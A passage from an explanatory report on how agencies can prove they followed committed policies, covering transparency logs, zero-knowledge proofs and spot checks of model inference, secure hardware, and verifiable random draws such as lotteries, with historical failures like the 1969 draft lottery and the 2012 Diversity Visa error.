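Under the standard, every receipt must support an inclusion proof, but support for consistency proofs is optional. Birkholz and colleagues require that everyone with access see the same sequence, but they let each service decide how to ensure this. An agency that buys such a service should therefore require consistency proofs and named witnesses in its contract. Entries may also appear in the log in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, unless the service's rules guarantee the same order.

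Recovery from a stolen key is another weakness. A service that loses control of its signing key can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This is a sensible way to remove forged entries, but it could also remove genuine ones. An agency can still prove the date of its commitment if it has an independent timestamp or a receipt from a second service.

Even if a log contains only hashes, outsiders can see when issuers make entries and in what order. They would learn that the agency had changed its policy in March, but not what the change was. This is a minor drawback for a tax authority worried about evasion and mostly a benefit to the public.

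### Secret laws and sealed orders

Some rules and decisions are far more sensitive than a fraud threshold. In 2017, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed a log for government agencies that operate under secret law. The system in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs and is designed to provide perfect privacy, meaning that no amount of computing power could reveal the hidden contents. Ordinary hash commitments don't offer that. The difference matters more in a public log because an adversary can copy the log now and attack it decades later with more powerful computers.

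The design also keeps the proofs short and lets an agency delete records, provided it accounts for the deletions. A variant charges an agency a fee based on what its records contain, for example when they show a violation, without revealing the contents. The full scheme can run on the Ethereum blockchain, and a simplified version with weaker guarantees can run on Bitcoin.

A year later Goldwasser and Park joined three colleagues to design AUDIT, a system for sealed surveillance orders. They listed its tested implementation among its advances over the earlier proposal. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* that American judges can order technology companies to hand over users' data and can seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. In 2016 US law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts.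 The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget to lift them. Abuse happens as well. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Under AUDIT, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with at least the date the seal expires. The police agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it supplies. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment. A forged order would have no matching entry from a judge, so the agency couldn't produce a valid proof.

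The team built three kinds of proof, each 287 bytes long, and tested them on messages of up to 1,232 bytes.

| What the proof shows | Size of the key needed to check it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever posted a commitment can open it | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments have the same contents | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment has the same contents as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

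The third kind shows that some recent order authorised a request without identifying the order, for cases where linking the two would reveal too much. Making a proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, a negligible delay when a surveillance request usually takes hours or days. The keys for making proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size.

These keys are generated from random values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together. The keys are then safe if at least one institution destroys its share of the random values.

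AUDIT can also publish totals, such as the number of orders addressed to Google, without any court revealing its own figure. Each judge splits the figure into twelve pieces and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts, whose computers jointly calculate the total. Someone with eleven of the pieces still learns nothing about the figure. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the pieces had arrived, but counting how many judges had exceeded some number of orders took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

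All these times come from a simulation of the courts on a single computer with 16 processor cores, using random data for the totals. The results therefore leave out network delays and the difficulty of getting hundreds of courthouses to install the system. In August 2018, MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with specific federal judges. It is unclear whether any court later adopted the system.

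### Entries that never reach the log

A log can be incomplete even when it proves that nobody altered or removed its entries. The invented agency could register a policy with a threshold of 0.70, get every witness to sign, and run an unregistered program with a threshold of 0.65. All the proofs would still be valid. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can by itself ensure that a log matches events in the world.

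AUDIT reduces the problem by involving parties who can report one another. If the police log one request and send the company a different one, the company can tell the judge. If the two collude, they can post nothing, or post false but consistent records. Frankle and colleagues then rely on the judge at a later trial to ask for the ledger entries before admitting the data as evidence. They also assume that the courts follow the procedure. A benefits agency can offer less assurance, because it writes the policy, scores the claims and keeps the files, and no second organisation sees each step.

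Refusals like the judge's also make the working systems effective. Chrome rejects an unlogged certificate, and an Apple device won't send data to unlogged software. Birkholz and colleagues observe that issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and they advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. For the invented agency, the law could make an investigation invalid unless the notice to the claimant includes an inclusion proof for the policy behind the investigation, and claimants' lawyers would soon learn to check for that proof.

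That rule only helps people who have a reason to complain. It doesn't reveal cases like the official's cousin, who scored 0.72 and was never investigated, because the cousin won't object to lenient treatment and there is no notice for anyone else to reject. To find such cases, an overseer needs a list of claims from a source the agency doesn't control, such as the treasury's payment records, and a rule that every paid claim must have a decision receipt in the log. The overseer can then ask for the file on any paid claim without a receipt.

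## Showing that each decision used the committed policy

Some operators run a different program from the approved one. Many parts of the United States allow only certified voting software, but according to Kroll and colleagues, voting machines have often run newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs. Updates to Ohio's voting systems just before the 2012 presidential election led to a lawsuit.

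The invented agency needs evidence that it applied policy number 7, with its threshold of 0.70, to each claim. Four methods can provide it.

| Method | What it reveals | Whom outsiders must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: an overseer reruns past decisions | The policy and the checked cases, to the overseer only | The overseer | Little computing, some staff time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only that the committed policy gives the committed outcome | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | Seconds to minutes of computing per decision |
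| Spot checks on a model's calculations | Some of the model's weights and intermediate results | The operator, not to forge those results | Milliseconds of computing and a few megabytes per decision |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which software ran | The hardware's manufacturer | Special processors, but little extra running time |

### Rerunning past decisions

Replay works only if the agency committed to the inputs and outcome of every claim when it made the decision, and entered those commitments in the log. An overseer can then check a sample:

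1. It picks claims from the log at random, without telling the agency in advance which ones.
2. The agency opens its commitment to the policy and its commitments to the inputs and outcomes of those claims.
3. The overseer checks the opened files against the published commitments.
4. It runs the policy on the inputs, using its own computer, and compares the results with the recorded outcomes.

If the agency could commit after seeing the sample, it could tidy up the records of the chosen claims and ignore the rest.

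Suppose 1 percent of the agency's decisions departed from the policy. A single random check has a 99 percent chance of finding no departure, so the chance that 300 checks all find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The overseer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one departure. That chance depends heavily on how many decisions departed from the policy.

| Departures among 40,000 decisions | Chance that 300 random checks find at least one |
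|---|---|
| 2,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 400 | 95% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.75% |

Random checks are therefore very good at catching a secret rule change. If the agency used a threshold of 0.65 and scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would wrongly investigate about 2,000 claims, and the overseer would almost certainly find at least one. Random checks are poor at catching favours, because an overseer who wanted a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 40 favours would need nearly 3,000 checks.

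If the model is simple, a computer can quickly rerun all 40,000 claims. Comparing the recorded inputs with each claimant's form and documents is slower because a person has to do it. At ten minutes a claim, checking 300 claims would take 50 hours, and checking all 40,000 would take more than 6,600. It is therefore best to rerun every claim by computer and check the documents for a sample.

Replay can also settle an individual dispute. Kroll and colleagues note that a court can require an operator to reveal the policy and the inputs, under a confidentiality order if necessary, and can then check both against the published commitments. But the public learns only that the court or auditor was satisfied, and can't tell whether it checked properly.

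### Proving a decision without revealing the policy

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check a decision, including people who may not see the policy or the claimant's file. Kroll and colleagues describe a method that uses three commitments: *A* to the policy, *B* to the inputs in a particular case, and *C* to the outcome. The operator leaves all three closed and proves this statement:

*I know a policy p, inputs x and an outcome y such that A opens to p, B opens to x, C opens to y, and applying p to x gives y.*

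For the claimant who scored 0.67, *p* is policy number 7, *x* is the 30 fields from her claim, and *y* is "no investigation". If the agency had secretly used a threshold of 0.65, the outcome would have been "investigate", and the agency couldn't have produced a valid proof linking that outcome to *A* and *B*. If the same *A* appears in everyone's proof, the agency applied the same policy to all of them.

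To prove this, the agency has to turn its program into equations. Suppose scores have four decimal places. The agency multiplies the score and the threshold by 10,000 to get the whole numbers 6,700 and 7,000. The score is below the threshold if the threshold minus the score minus one isn't negative, and here the result is 7,000 − 6,700 − 1 = 299. The agency commits to 299 as 14 binary digits. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1, and that together they equal the threshold minus the score minus one, without revealing any of the numbers. If the score had reached the threshold, the result would have been negative, and no set of 14 binary digits could represent it. The rest of the program becomes a much larger set of equations, and a short proof shows that all of them hold.

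Economists have studied a similar problem. They use the word "mechanism" for a set of rules that turns people's bids or reports into an outcome, such as a sale at a certain price. The poet Goethe once wanted to sell a new poem at a secret minimum price that he couldn't later change, so he left the price with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, show how to commit to a hidden mechanism and run it without such a go-between. Their method takes three messages:

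1. The designer sends a commitment to the mechanism, with a proof that the mechanism has certain promised properties.
2. The participant sends a bid or other report.
3. The designer sends the outcome, with a proof that the committed mechanism produced it from that report.

The participant learns nothing about the mechanism beyond the promised properties, the outcome, and whatever follows from them. The method works for any mechanism, and the paper includes simple proofs for comparing secret numbers such as prices. These proofs would suit a policy with a secret threshold. The guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve without enormous computing power, which nobody is assumed to have, and they leave a tiny chance of error.

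The agency could therefore convince a claimant that it had followed its policy without showing the policy to an auditor. A court or regulator would still need to punish the agency if a proof failed. Outcomes can also leak information about the policy. If one claimant knows that she scored 0.69 and wasn't investigated, and another knows that he scored 0.71 and was, together they can work out that the threshold is above 0.69 and no higher than 0.71. The agency can limit this by keeping the scores secret.

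Bamberger and colleagues apply the same idea to tax audits. They suggest that a review board approve a public procedure for certifying audit-selection algorithms. Every audit would then come with a proof that a certified algorithm had selected the taxpayer, while the algorithm and the data stayed secret. If a contractor kept its code secret from the agency using it, the contractor would have to produce the proofs.

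### What proofs cost and which policies they can cover

Making a proof typically takes 1,000 or more times as much computing as making the decision, because the prover has to perform computationally heavy cryptography for every small step of the calculation (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*).

Recent measurements cover models of very different sizes. *Bionetta* (2025) reports times for small image-recognition networks. *zkComposer* (2026) includes a test of zkGPT, which proves runs of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Anchuri and colleagues timed another system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) covers a 64-layer language model with an input of about 4,000 tokens.

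| Model | Time to make one proof | Time for 40,000 claims on one machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small image networks | 3 to 25 seconds | 34 hours to 11 days | *Bionetta* |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | 148 seconds | 68 days | *zkComposer* |
| Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 180 days | Anchuri and colleagues |
| 64-layer language model | 92 seconds | 43 days | *Sable* |

The machines and tasks differed, so the table doesn't rank the systems. The GPT-2 test used a computer with 192 processor cores, which took less than a tenth of a second to produce the answer without the proof. The *Sable* figure leaves out about 24 minutes of one-time preparation on each machine. More importantly, *Sable* doesn't yet have the part that would keep the model secret, so its proofs show that a calculation is correct but aren't zero-knowledge.

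Checking is much quicker. The image-network proofs took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds to check, so a claimant's phone could do it.

Some published times need more caution. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a proof into pieces, one for each layer of a model, so that several processors can work at once. Its figure of about two minutes for a model the size of GPT-2 on 12 graphics processors is a projection. In its test on an ordinary processor, working in parallel made the job only 2.66 times faster. zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads. Other figures are for training, such as the 15.7 to 130.6 seconds that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Those proofs cover selected training operations and don't show which model made a particular decision.

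Proofs are already practical for simple policies, such as points formulas, eligibility rules written as code, and small statistical models. The invented agency's decision-tree model should be among the easier cases. If it had 200 trees, each making five comparisons in turn, it would make only 1,000 comparisons per claim, whereas the larger image networks perform millions of multiplications. Melissaris and colleagues tested tree models of about this size, but they timed proofs of training, so the expectation that this model would be easier is an inference from the amount of arithmetic. Proofs may also be feasible for ranking systems, since *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions software that can produce them for Twitter's recommendation model.

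Proving every decision still takes a lot of computation when a language model reads a long case file and writes an assessment. But the operator can return an answer immediately and prove it later if an auditor selects it, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. At 388 seconds each, proofs for a sample of 300 claims would take about 32 hours. The operator must already have committed to the inputs and outcomes, or it could alter them before making the proof.

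A proof also has to use the same arithmetic as the real decision. Many proof systems replace a model's fractions with whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. If the agency scored claims in ordinary arithmetic but proved the scores in this simplified form, claims close to the threshold could get a different result in the proof. The agency should either make its decisions in the simplified form or use a system such as *Sable*, which reproduces the original calculation exactly.

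Gong and colleagues also show that a valid proof over committed weights does not guarantee that a substantial model did the computation. This matters most to customers who pay for a large model.

### Spot checks on a model's calculations

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper test for neural networks, in return for a weaker guarantee. A neural network calculates in layers, and each node in a layer gets its value from nodes in the layer before:

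*aⱼ* = *φ*(Σ *wᵢⱼ aᵢ*).

Here *aⱼ* is the node's value, each *aᵢ* is the value of a node that feeds into it, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight on that connection, and *φ* is a fixed function. The operator commits to all the weights in advance and, for each decision, to every value the network calculated. The checker then picks an output node at random, picks one of the nodes that feed into it, and continues in this way back to the input. At each node on this path, the operator opens the relevant values and weights, and the checker repeats the calculation.

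On the computer that took 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof, committing to all the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, so proofs for 40,000 claims would fill about 136 gigabytes. The proof also reveals the weights and values along the path, which makes the method unsuitable for a very sensitive model unless somebody adds a way to hide them.

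Anchuri and colleagues call the guarantee "other-model soundness". It applies when an operator runs a different model, gets a substantially different answer and commits to the values that model actually calculated. A random path will then very probably contain a sum that doesn't match the committed weights. The check would catch a company that charged for one model and ran a cheaper one, provided it didn't forge the intermediate values.

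Their experiments support the guarantee for the models they tried. They trained two image networks of the same design, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They compared the networks on 3,522 pictures of dogs, using 50 random paths for each picture. All 176,100 paths showed a mismatch, even though both networks recognised dogs well. They found the same with two closely related versions of Llama-2-7B, but used only 25 pieces of text. The mismatch grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

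The team also tried to cheat by constructing false intermediate values for Llama-2-7B. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing, but the team acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

An operator that can commit to any values it likes is more likely to escape detection, because it can alter one value in a wide layer and make everything after it consistent. A random path passes through that value with a probability of at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of nodes in the widest layer. For a layer of 4,096 nodes, the checker would need more than 12,000 paths to have a 95 percent chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against every kind of cheating by a language model as an open problem. They say that their guarantee extends easily to models with a yes-or-no output, because a cheat can only reverse the answer. This seems to conflict with the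 1/*N* limit, since changing one value may be enough to reverse the answer.

The method therefore works best for repeated audits of an operator that would face a heavy penalty if caught. It protects an individual claimant less when an official wants to target them. The last step, comparing the score with the threshold, is so simple that the checker should verify it every time.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle a disagreement between two computers when at least one is honest. The computers compare their intermediate results at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where the disagreement began, and so on until one disputed step remains. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds, and a referee repeats only the disputed step. An auditor whose replay disagreed with the agency's record could use this method to find where the two calculations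 first differed.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation containing the program's hash. The overseer then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

The agency can use this without revealing its policy. The protected program can be short and public. It reads the secret policy files, recalculates the commitment *A*, scores the claim and signs the result. An overseer who trusts the chip then knows that the policy behind *A* produced the outcome. Because the program runs at close to normal speed, the method can cover every decision, including those that use a large language model.

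*Governing Actions, Not Agents* describes a system that accepts either attestation or a zero-knowledge proof as evidence that approved code produced a result. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics that anyone can examine, while attestation depends on the manufacturer to design the chip well and guard its keys. A dishonest manufacturer, or one under government pressure, could vouch for software that wasn't running.

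An attacker who gets the key out of a chip can do the same. In 2018 researchers extracted such keys from Intel's secure hardware with an attack called Foreshadow. The danger is greater when the agency under suspicion keeps the computer in its own building, where it has plenty of time to tamper with the machine. Having another organisation host the computer would reduce this risk.

For the invented agency's simple model, zero-knowledge proofs are practical and require less trust. An operator using a large language model would do better to attest every decision and have an overseer replay a random sample on different hardware.

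### False inputs and human overrides

None of the four methods checks whether the recorded inputs are correct. If a clerk types a claimant's income as 300 instead of 3,000, by mistake or on purpose, the policy will give the wrong score, and the proof will still be valid.

Signed inputs can help. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, each outside source signs the fact it supplies together with an identifier for the action and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse the fact for another action or after it expires. For example, an employer could sign a claimant's income along with her claim number, and the agency then couldn't change the figure without invalidating the signature. The signature shows only who supplied the figure, and the employer may have got it wrong.

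The agency might also score a claim several times with slightly different inputs and keep the result it prefers. To prevent this, it should log *B*, the commitment to the inputs, before it runs the policy. The rules should allow only one *B* per claim, and the agency should log any correction as a new entry with a reason.

Human overrides need their own record. If a supervisor cancels an investigation for one of the three listed reasons, the proof still correctly shows that the program recommended an investigation, but the claimant never faces one. The agency should commit separately to the program's result and to what the official did, including the official's name and the reason. An overseer can confirm that the reason is on the list, but has to look at the case to judge whether the reason was true.

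### A receipt for every claim

Kroll and colleagues suggest that operators could give proofs to the people they decide about along with the results. A decision receipt is a good way to do this. The receipt below is an invented example for the claimant who scored 0.67, with the commitments shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Number 6,027, received 24 February |
| Policy | Claims investigation policy, number 7, for claims received from 1 February |
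| Commitment to the policy (*A*) | 9f2c…41be |
| Timestamp for the policy | Token signed 8 January; copy attached |
| Commitment to the inputs (*B*) | 37a0…c86d; 30 fields and key attached |
| Commitment to the score | e51b…907a; key available to the overseer or a court |
| Commitment to the program's result (*C*) | 0d84…b3f2; key to follow by 10 September |
| Commitment to any action by an official | 62ce…18d5; key to follow by 10 September |
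| Proof | File showing that *A* applied to *B* gives the committed score and result |
| Issued | 10 March, signed by the agency |
| Log | Entry 51,207; inclusion proof attached |

The agency seals the result because it may not want to warn people that it is about to investigate them, or reassure cheats that it isn't. Sending the receipt on 10 March still fixes the result on that date. The agency sends the keys after six months or when an inspector contacts the claimant, whichever is sooner. In this case, the keys will reveal "no investigation" and "no action by an official". The log holds the same commitments but none of the claimant's details or keys.

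The claimant can immediately compare the 30 fields with her own form and report any mistake before it causes harm. Her software can also confirm that the receipt is in the log, that *A* matches the public entry for policy number 7, and that the proof is valid. If some fields are confidential, such as a tip from a neighbour, the agency can commit to them separately and open them only to the overseer.

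Because she holds a signed copy, the agency can't give the court different inputs or claim it used another policy if she appeals. Kroll and colleagues caution that most people are ill-equipped to review a computerised decision even when they have the full details. Most claimants would therefore rely on an app or an advice centre to check their receipts.

### Finding decisions outside the system

Even if every receipt is valid, some decisions may not have one. An inspector might open an investigation after a phone call from a colleague, or an official might keep a cousin's claim from reaching the scoring program.

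The agency can prevent some of this by requiring a receipt before anyone acts. The system in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* blocks a protected action unless all the required evidence is present. Similarly, the agency's case software could block an investigation from being opened without a valid receipt. But such a system protects only the actions on its list, and an inspector could still make an unofficial visit.

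Claimants can help find missing receipts. Suppose the agency tells everyone to expect a receipt within a month but secretly leaves out 200 people. If each claimant has a 2 percent chance of checking, the probability that at least one of the 200 notices is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. The agency could lower the chance of being caught by leaving out people who are unlikely to check.

Published totals can expose cases that no claimant reports, such as the cousin's. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the invented agency might publish the following for the year.

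| Published total | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 40,000 |
| Program recommended an investigation | 12,000 |
| Supervisors cancelled the investigation | 60 |
| Investigations opened | 11,940 |
| Claims not investigated | 28,060 |

Outsiders can't add up sealed results themselves. Bamberger and colleagues address a similar problem with government statistics by having the publisher commit to the raw data and then prove that it calculated the published figures from those data. The receipts already contain the necessary commitments, so the agency could prove its totals without revealing any individual's result.

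The overseer should then compare the totals with figures from outside the system. If the inspectors' travel and pay records show 11,955 investigations, 15 began outside the system. If the treasury paid 40,010 claims, at least ten never received a receipt. Sixty cancellations is a small number compared with 12,000, but the overseer should look more closely if one supervisor made 50 of them.

An operator can also add cases that don't exist. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator could do this when running a lottery among a secret list of applicants, and they note that proving there are no extra entries is technically difficult. They point to research on secure voting, which has to prevent officials from adding ballots. The benefits agency could use invented claims to dilute the overseer's sample. If 400 of its 40,000 real decisions departed from the policy, and it added 40,000 invented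 claims with perfect records, the chance that 300 random checks would find a departure would fall from 95 percent to 78 percent.

The best defence is to have a body outside the agency receive and number the claims. That body can publish the count each day and give the list to the overseer, which then samples real claims and asks for the receipt for each. A missing receipt counts as a departure from the policy, and the agency gains nothing by adding false receipts.

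## Lotteries and other decisions that use chance

The invented agency's policy always gives the same answer for the same claim, but other policies use chance on purpose. A tax authority may audit some returns at random so that everyone who cheats risks an audit, and a lottery can share out places fairly when too many people qualify. Kroll and colleagues set three conditions for a fair draw: the operator can't control the outcome, can't predict it, and must accept the first result.

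Without those conditions, an operator can pass off a deliberate choice as a random one. Suppose the agency also investigates a random 1% of claims below its threshold to learn how much fraud its scores miss. An official who wants to harass the claimant with a score of 0.67 can open an investigation and call it a random check. Any claim below the threshold could have been picked, so nothing in her file shows that the official chose her.

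### Re-running until the result suits

An operator can also cheat with an honest program, by running it privately many times and publishing the run it prefers. If an applicant has a probability *p* of selection in each run, the chance of at least one selection in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An applicant with a 10 percent chance in each run has about a 99 percent chance of being selected at least once in 44 runs (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). If the operator wants two such applicants selected in the same run, the chance per run is about 1 percent, and the operator needs 459 runs to be equally confident. A machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few results an hour, but a computer can do thousands of runs in minutes.

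The published result came from the approved program and the real list of applicants. A reviewer with the program, its source code and the list would find nothing wrong.

### Fixing everything before the seed

A program doesn't need fresh randomness for each choice. It can compute all of its random choices from a single recorded value, the seed, using a cryptographic function whose results look random but are the same every time. Anyone with the program, the list and the seed can then repeat the draw exactly. The operator must not choose the seed, or change anything else after learning it, so the order of the steps matters:

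1. The operator commits to the program. It also announces where the seed will come from and at what time.
2. It closes entries, gives each entrant a number, and commits to the numbered list.
3. At the announced time, the outside source produces the seed.
4. The program computes the result from the list and the seed, and the operator publishes the result and the seed.

If the operator could still edit the program after seeing the seed, 44 harmless-looking edits would give the same advantage as 44 re-runs. The operator could also change the result by renumbering the entrants. A right to cancel the draw because of a "technical fault" would also give the operator a second try, so the rules should specify beforehand which faults count and where the replacement seed will come from.

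A simple way to do the last step is to hash the seed together with each entrant's number, rank the entrants by their hashes, and select from the top of the ranking. The order in which the program processes entries then doesn't affect the result. If the operator also publishes the hash of the last successful entrant, each unsuccessful entrant can calculate their own hash and confirm that it ranks lower, without seeing anyone else's entry.

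The invented agency could use the same method for its random checks. Each evening it commits to the numbered list of claims received that day, and the next morning it takes a seed from a public source. It hashes the seed with each claim number, converts the hash to a fraction between 0 and 1, and investigates a claim below the threshold if the fraction is less than 0.01. A claimant who is told she was picked at random can check the calculation, so an official can't single her out over a personal grudge and pass it off as chance.

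### Who supplies the seed

Every source of seeds has drawbacks, and the best choice is often the one that the entrants are most likely to trust.

| Source | How it works | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Public draw | Someone rolls dice or draws numbered balls in front of witnesses | A cheat can weight the dice, or put some balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones |
| NIST beacon | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly publishes random values based on quantum measurements | Everyone has to trust one government agency |
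| Distributed beacon, such as drand | Several organisations jointly produce each value | If enough of them collude, they can predict future values |
| Bitcoin | The seed comes from a block that doesn't exist yet | Whoever finds the block can discard it if the seed is unwelcome, at the cost of the reward |
| Entrants | The operator mixes together a number from each entrant | Whoever contributes last can choose a number to suit |

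The doubts about NIST come from a different project, a method of generating random numbers that it standardised in 2007. Cryptographers already knew then that the method could contain a back door, and evidence later emerged that the US National Security Agency had very likely put one there. Kroll and colleagues mention that this made people distrust the beacon, but they think the beacon may still be good enough for some purposes.

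A group of companies and universities launched drand in 2019 to avoid relying on any one organisation. Each value is a digital signature that a minimum number of members must make together, and anyone can check it against the group's public key. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members can't steer the value. But if enough members colluded, they could work out next week's seed today and tell a friend which entry number to ask for.

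Entrants can prevent the last contributor from choosing a convenient number by all committing to their numbers first and revealing them afterwards. However, someone may refuse to reveal. If the rules leave out any number that stays hidden, six accomplices can wait until everyone else has revealed, then choose among 64 combinations of revealing and withholding. A friend with a 10 percent chance in each combination has a 99.9 percent chance of being selected in at least one. The rules therefore need a way to recover missing numbers, such as a sealed copy held by a third party.

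Kroll and colleagues suggest that mixing several sources of randomness may be the best option. For example, the operator could commit to a secret random value before entries open, then hash it together with a beacon value published after entries close to produce the seed. The operator can't steer the seed because its value is already fixed, and the people who run the beacon can't because they don't know the operator's value. They would have to work together to cheat. The operator should deposit its secret value with a third party. Otherwise, it could claim to have lost the value whenever it disliked the result.

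The seed also needs many possible values. Three dice rolled in order have only 216 possible results, so before committing, an operator could test a million trivial variations of its program and keep the one in which a friend wins for the most results. That would raise the friend's chance from 10 percent to about 20 percent, even with fair dice. Fifty rolls have about 8 × 10³⁸ possible results, which makes the gain from this trick negligible.

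The Internet Engineering Task Force has for years used a public seed to choose the ten voting members of the committee that selects its leaders. Under a procedure it published in 2004, the organiser posts a numbered list of volunteers and names future events, such as particular state lottery draws, that will supply the seed. After those events, anyone can put the results into a published program and get the same ten names. If one of the ten is ineligible, the next person in the ranking takes the place, so nobody has a reason to hold a new draw. New York City offers a weaker check, because families can look up the random number that helps decide a child's place at an oversubscribed school, but can't tell from the number alone how the city generated it.

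### The 1969 draft and Hot Lotto

A public draw can go wrong without any cheating. In December 1969 US officials drew capsules containing all 366 possible birthdays to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. They had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly, so dates late in the year tended to come out first. The military eventually called up men with the first 195 dates drawn. A fair draw would have put about 16 or 17 of December's 31 dates in that group, but 26 were in it. (Kroll and colleagues mention this lottery as a warning but say that the early months suffered most, which is the wrong way round.)

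A badly mixed drum does less harm if it supplies only a seed. Poor mixing of the December capsules favoured or hurt particular people because each capsule stood for a birthday. If officials had hashed the order of the draw to get a seed and computed the ranking from that seed, the effects of poor mixing would have had no connection with anyone's birthday.

Eddie Tipton, who carried out the Hot Lotto fraud, was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the game for several US states. He installed software that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year, and he and his associates bought tickets for those draws. The numbers were normal on other dates, so a test on an ordinary day would have missed the fraud. He pleaded guilty in 2017. His scheme relied on the lottery's own computer to generate the random values, so an outside seed drawn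 after ticket sales closed would have defeated it.

### The Diversity Visa Lottery

The US Diversity Visa Lottery offers up to 55,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that have recently sent few immigrants to the United States. Millions of people enter online. Financial Express' *US Announces major Green Card lottery rule changes* (2026) explains that the visas are divided among six regions and that no country can receive more than 7 percent of them. A computer ranks the entries for each region at random, and the State Department selects people from the top of each ranking. Those selected must still meet education or work requirements and pass the usual checks to get a visa.

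In May 2011 the department posted the results for the 2012 programme and then withdrew them. According to IEEE Spectrum, about 22,000 of the nearly 15 million people who had registered had learned that they were selected. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the department said that because of a computer error the results were not the fair, random selection that the law requires. It promised a new draw from the original entries. Some people who lost their places sued, but a federal court dismissed the case that July.

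The department's Inspector General reported on the failure in the *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011). For years the department had ranked entries with a commercial statistics package. In November 2010 the managers of its consular computer office decided to replace it with a contractor's program, which contained a coding error. The program took 98 percent of its selections from the first two days of the 30-day entry period. If people had entered at a steady rate, a random draw would have taken about 7 percent from those days. The program also picked several members of the same families. Entries were numbered in the order they arrived, so a ranking that roughly followed those numbers would explain both patterns.

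The contractor had tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of selections was correct. A completely non-random draw can pass both tests. Counting the selections by date of entry would have exposed the error in minutes. The same contractor wrote, tested and installed the program, and the department's independent testing team took no part. The firm that ran the old software didn't know the software had been replaced and was preparing to run the draw as usual. Senior staff in the Visa Office learned of the change only after the draw had failed. The Office of Inspector General recommended that the department enforce its own development procedures, put one directorate in charge of the lottery, write a plan for the 2013 draw, and review each programme afterwards.

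The State Department said it had no evidence that anyone caused the error on purpose, according to Nextgov's *Visa Lottery Halted by Computer Glitch* (2011), and the Inspector General's account points to poor management. People noticed this failure because it was so large. If an official had re-run a working program until a friend was selected, the dates of entry would have looked normal. The department had a good reason to hold a second draw, but entrants had no way to confirm that it ran that draw only once.

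### How Kroll and colleagues would run it

Kroll and colleagues believed that the lottery's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system without recording them, so nobody could repeat a draw. They point out that doubts about the draw can endanger winners, because some people suspect that the US government picks its friends as winners, and winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators. Winners therefore need to be able to convince neighbours who never entered that the selection was random.

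Publishing the list of entrants would help outsiders check, but many people don't want anyone to know they applied. Replacing names with code numbers isn't enough, because the department could wait for the draw and then assign the winning numbers to people it favoured. In the redesign, the department would:

- publish a commitment to its program in the Federal Register long before the draw;
- commit to all the data in every application, which ties each code number to one person;
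- combine random values from a public ceremony with a value it had published before anyone applied and with a hash of each applicant's data;
- publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications, produces the announced results.

The ceremony has to take place after entries close. Otherwise, an applicant could keep changing a small detail, such as the spelling of a street name, until the hash gave a winning position. An oversight body would also compare the program with the statute, since the proof would be valid even if the program had a coding error.

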